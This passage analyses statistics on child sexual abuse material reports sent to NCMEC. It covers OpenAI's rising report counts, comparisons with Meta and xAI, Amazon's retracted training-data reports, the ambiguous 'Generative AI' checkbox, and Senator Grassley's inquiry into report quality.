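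| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Content per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.43 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 0.99 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.00 |

Reports rose about 79-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second. Neither column is a count of offenders, victims or distinct images. OpenAI counts a piece of content again when it finds the same item in another account, so the 126,226 pieces could include far fewer distinct images.

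Reports averaged more than three items each in early 2024 and just under one a year later. An average near one could mean that OpenAI files a separate report for almost every item. But the average would also be one if half the reports had two items each and the other half had none because they concerned text or added to earlier cases. The 2024 average is even harder to interpret, since a few large cases could have produced it. If 850 of the 947 reports had one item each, the other 97 would need only about 25 each to reach the total.

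The averages can't show whether OpenAI follows its own advice to combine related files into one report. The average barely changed in 2026, but OpenAI published that advice in April, so at most half of the period came afterwards. How companies combine reports affects the counts. The CyberTipline's 20.5 million reports in 2024 covered 29.2 million incidents, according to Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline Report Says About Child Safety*.

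### Why OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold

OpenAI told WIRED that the jump happened because it had expanded its capacity to review material, more of its products accepted images, and more people were using them. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the jump user growth could explain.

Reports rose 79-fold, while the pieces of content reported rose 23-fold. The difference, a factor of about 3.5, comes from a drop in content per report, some of which may only reflect a change in how OpenAI files reports. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled in a year, so reported content per weekly user rose almost sixfold.

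Better detection and review could explain much of this remaining rise. OpenAI uses Thorn's tools to scan uploads, and it announced their partnership in April 2024, more than halfway through the period with only 947 reports. Any shortage of reviewers would also have kept that count down. The REPORT Act widened the reporting duty in May 2024, but this probably matters less because most of OpenAI's reports seem to involve files.

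Abuse may also have increased. Each new product that accepts images gives offenders another place to upload them and OpenAI another place to find them. The Sora video app did not contribute to the increase, because OpenAI released it after the period ended. To tell whether abuse per user rose, OpenAI would have to run the same detector, at the same threshold, on a sample of uploads from each year. Without that comparison, the early 2024 count of 947 is a poor baseline, because it probably reflects how little OpenAI was detecting and processing more than how little abuse there was.

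### How the volume compares

In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into the quality of reports from eight companies that together filed 81 percent of all CyberTipline reports in 2025. The totals and complaints below come from NCMEC's reply to Grassley, as summarized in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). OpenAI was not one of the eight, and its row covers only half a year.

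| Company | Reports in 2025 | A main complaint from NCMEC |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Many enticement and trafficking reports were unusable |
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation |
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | No report had location or suspect information |
| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Reports about chats lacked substance |
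| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | Missing account and location details; reports of adult and gore content |
| xAI | Over 135,000 | Over 90 percent originally had too little user information |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Only 4 percent had any location information |
| OpenAI | 75,027 (January–June) | Not in the inquiry |
| Roblox | Over 65,000 | Failed to identify child victims in reports about chats |

The closest comparison is with xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. At its first-half pace, OpenAI would have filed about 150,000 reports in 2025, slightly more than xAI. The two were close again in 2026, when OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half. xAI had filed over 127,000 by the time Grassley released its reply in June, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*. However, xAI's totals may count some cases twice because it resubmitted its older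 reports with fuller details.

Other AI developers' report counts are harder to compare with OpenAI's. Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft also report to NCMEC, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*. But WIRED found that Google doesn't separate AI-related reports from the rest, so its total would combine reports from Gemini with those from its other services.

Comparing reports per user can mislead just as badly as comparing total reports, even though it seems fairer. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and Meta's apps had about 3.5 billion daily users. OpenAI filed about 107 reports per million weekly users in half a year. Half of Meta's annual total works out to about 1,570 per million daily users, roughly 15 times as many.

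The difference in report rates doesn't mean ChatGPT is 15 times safer than Meta's apps. People use Meta's apps to contact strangers and forward files, so adults can approach children directly and one viral video can lead to thousands of reports. People mainly use ChatGPT to talk to a machine, one person at a time. OpenAI's count also includes abuse through other companies' products, whose users may never have opened ChatGPT. Report rates also depend on detection, and a company that scanned nothing would have the lowest rate. NCMEC's *Data Insights* (2025) warns that the organization's figures are not a comprehensive indicator of how much exploitation occurs on a particular platform.

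### Amazon's million reports

Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Almost all of the 2025 reports were wrong.

Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models, comparing their hashes with those of known CSAM. Amazon told Engadget that it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold" for matches (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, 2026). It removed the matches from its training data and reported them to NCMEC without having a person check them first.

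Police could not act on any of these reports. Amazon said it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, because the data came from third parties and Amazon lacked the details police would need. But Amazon has since given NCMEC some useful information, the web addresses of the material it confirmed.

The public began to misunderstand the report counts in July 2025, when the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. NCMEC had received 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill later cited the article.

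In January 2026 Bloomberg revealed that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. The Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn pointed out the same day, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, that at least 78 percent of the 485,000 reports therefore did not involve AI-made images. Pfefferkorn initially took Amazon's reports to be real CSAM found in training data, but that also turned out to be mostly wrong.

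After human review, Amazon confirmed only 4,376 of its 1,098,047 training-data reports, or 0.4 percent, and retracted the other 1,093,671. But Amazon had scanned "billions" of files, so it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 1,800. Hash matching with a loose enough threshold can therefore produce far more false alarms than real finds, just as a classifier can.

NCMEC originally put AI-related reports for 2025 at 1.5 million. By late November 2026, it had cut this to "more than 400,000" and no longer mentioned Amazon's reports alongside the figure. But its total for all reports in 2025 was still 21.3 million. Removing the reports Amazon retracted would have lowered that total by about 1.1 million, so NCMEC has probably not removed them.

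### What the "Generative AI" box counts

Part of the confusion came from NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI." According to NCMEC's technical documentation, the label means that a file is believed to contain AI-generated content. In practice, Pfefferkorn found, companies tick it for very different things:

- a new image that someone made with AI
- known CSAM in a training dataset
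- a typed request for CSAM, with no image
- an attempt to upload known CSAM as part of a prompt

Pfefferkorn argued that NCMEC had known about this ambiguity for at least a year and should have corrected the public misunderstanding. She asked it to replace the box with more specific options. She also blamed Amazon, saying it could have explained its reports in a few sentences.

NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year upgrade that would allow more detailed reporting, but that companies choose what to report, so a better form would help only if they filled it in. Amazon had not included the files or their hashes. NCMEC also said it had learned of the false positives only the week before. More options would have let Amazon label its reports correctly, but even with a better form, NCMEC could not have seen that the matches were false without files to check.

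Questions about the definition continued in June 2026, when the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to NCMEC to ask what it meant by a "generative AI nexus."

In March 2026 NCMEC published a breakdown of its AI-related reports for 2025, leaving out Amazon's.

| What the report involved | Reports |
|---|---|
| Using AI tools on a CSAM file without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was used | Over 133,000 |
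| Trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded image and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| CSAM in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming | Over 3,000 |

These categories add up to about 330,000, about 70,000 fewer than NCMEC's current total. Only about 7,000 reports clearly involved a user who had made or possessed AI-generated CSAM. The true number could be much higher because 133,000 reports were too vague to classify.

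NCMEC also reports a total of more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. This is the sum of the 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000 in the table, so most of these reports come from the category without text prompts. NCMEC described the users in that category as altering or manipulating files, but the summary that Grassley released describes them more broadly as using AI to "engage with or alter" a file. If "engage with" includes uploading an existing photograph and asking a chatbot about it, some of the 182,000 reports involve no attempt to make anything.

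OpenAI's own count suggests the same problem. The *Times* attributed about 75,000 of the AI-related reports in early 2025 to OpenAI, which filed 75,027 reports in total. NCMEC therefore seems to have counted all of OpenAI's reports as AI-related, including those about ordinary photographs that users uploaded. OpenAI filed about 70 percent of that half-year's AI-related reports, excluding Amazon's.

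The match between OpenAI's and NCMEC's counts also shows that OpenAI published about the number of reports it sent, but not how many cases it missed. The 2024 study *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* examined how far such figures can be trusted, using disclosures from 15 technology companies and two nonprofits, including NCMEC.

Comparisons with earlier years have the same weakness. NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. If Amazon ticked the AI box on its 30,759 reports from 2024, they make up almost half of that year's total. The later retractions covered only reports from 2025, so they did not reduce the 2024 total.

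### Whether police can use the reports

In a statement quoted in The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into 8 tech giants*, NCMEC complained that companies "regularly tout" their report numbers without disclosing that millions of reports lack basic information.

OpenAI compares well on the limited evidence available. Unlike Amazon AI Services and xAI, it is not on NCMEC's list of companies whose reports mostly lacked jurisdiction data, and Grassley left it out of his inquiry. Report volume alone doesn't explain that omission, because he included Roblox, which filed fewer reports in all of 2025 than OpenAI did in six months. Neither NCMEC nor Grassley has published an assessment of OpenAI's reports, so the absence of criticism is only indirect evidence that the reports are good.

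xAI's case shows how much a company can change when someone presses it. NCMEC met xAI's staff in 2025 about their reports, and then took the problem to X Corp., the related company that runs the social network X. After X Corp. intervened, xAI resubmitted all its past reports with more user information, including locations. xAI told Grassley that it now adds IP addresses and session data. Its reports also include the prompt behind a generated image where there is one, which OpenAI recommends as well.

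By August 2026 NCMEC was reporting improvements at all eight companies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people check its findings from the public web before it reports them, and its reports include files and source addresses. Grindr resubmitted about 7,000 reports with better location information and promised to do the same for another 54,000. TikTok greatly reduced its reports of irrelevant content. Grassley's office credits his inquiry for these changes, but NCMEC had already noted progress at Meta and xAI when the inquiry opened.

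Feedback from police is a more direct measure of quality. Investigators closed 28 percent of Facebook's reports and 36 percent of Instagram's because the reports lacked the information needed to open a case, according to The Washington Times (2026). Police rated as unusable more than 80 percent of the Snapchat reports on which they gave feedback, although they may be more likely to comment on bad reports. OpenAI's half-yearly disclosures give the number of reports and pieces of content but no comparable measure of quality, such as how many reports included a location or led to an investigation.
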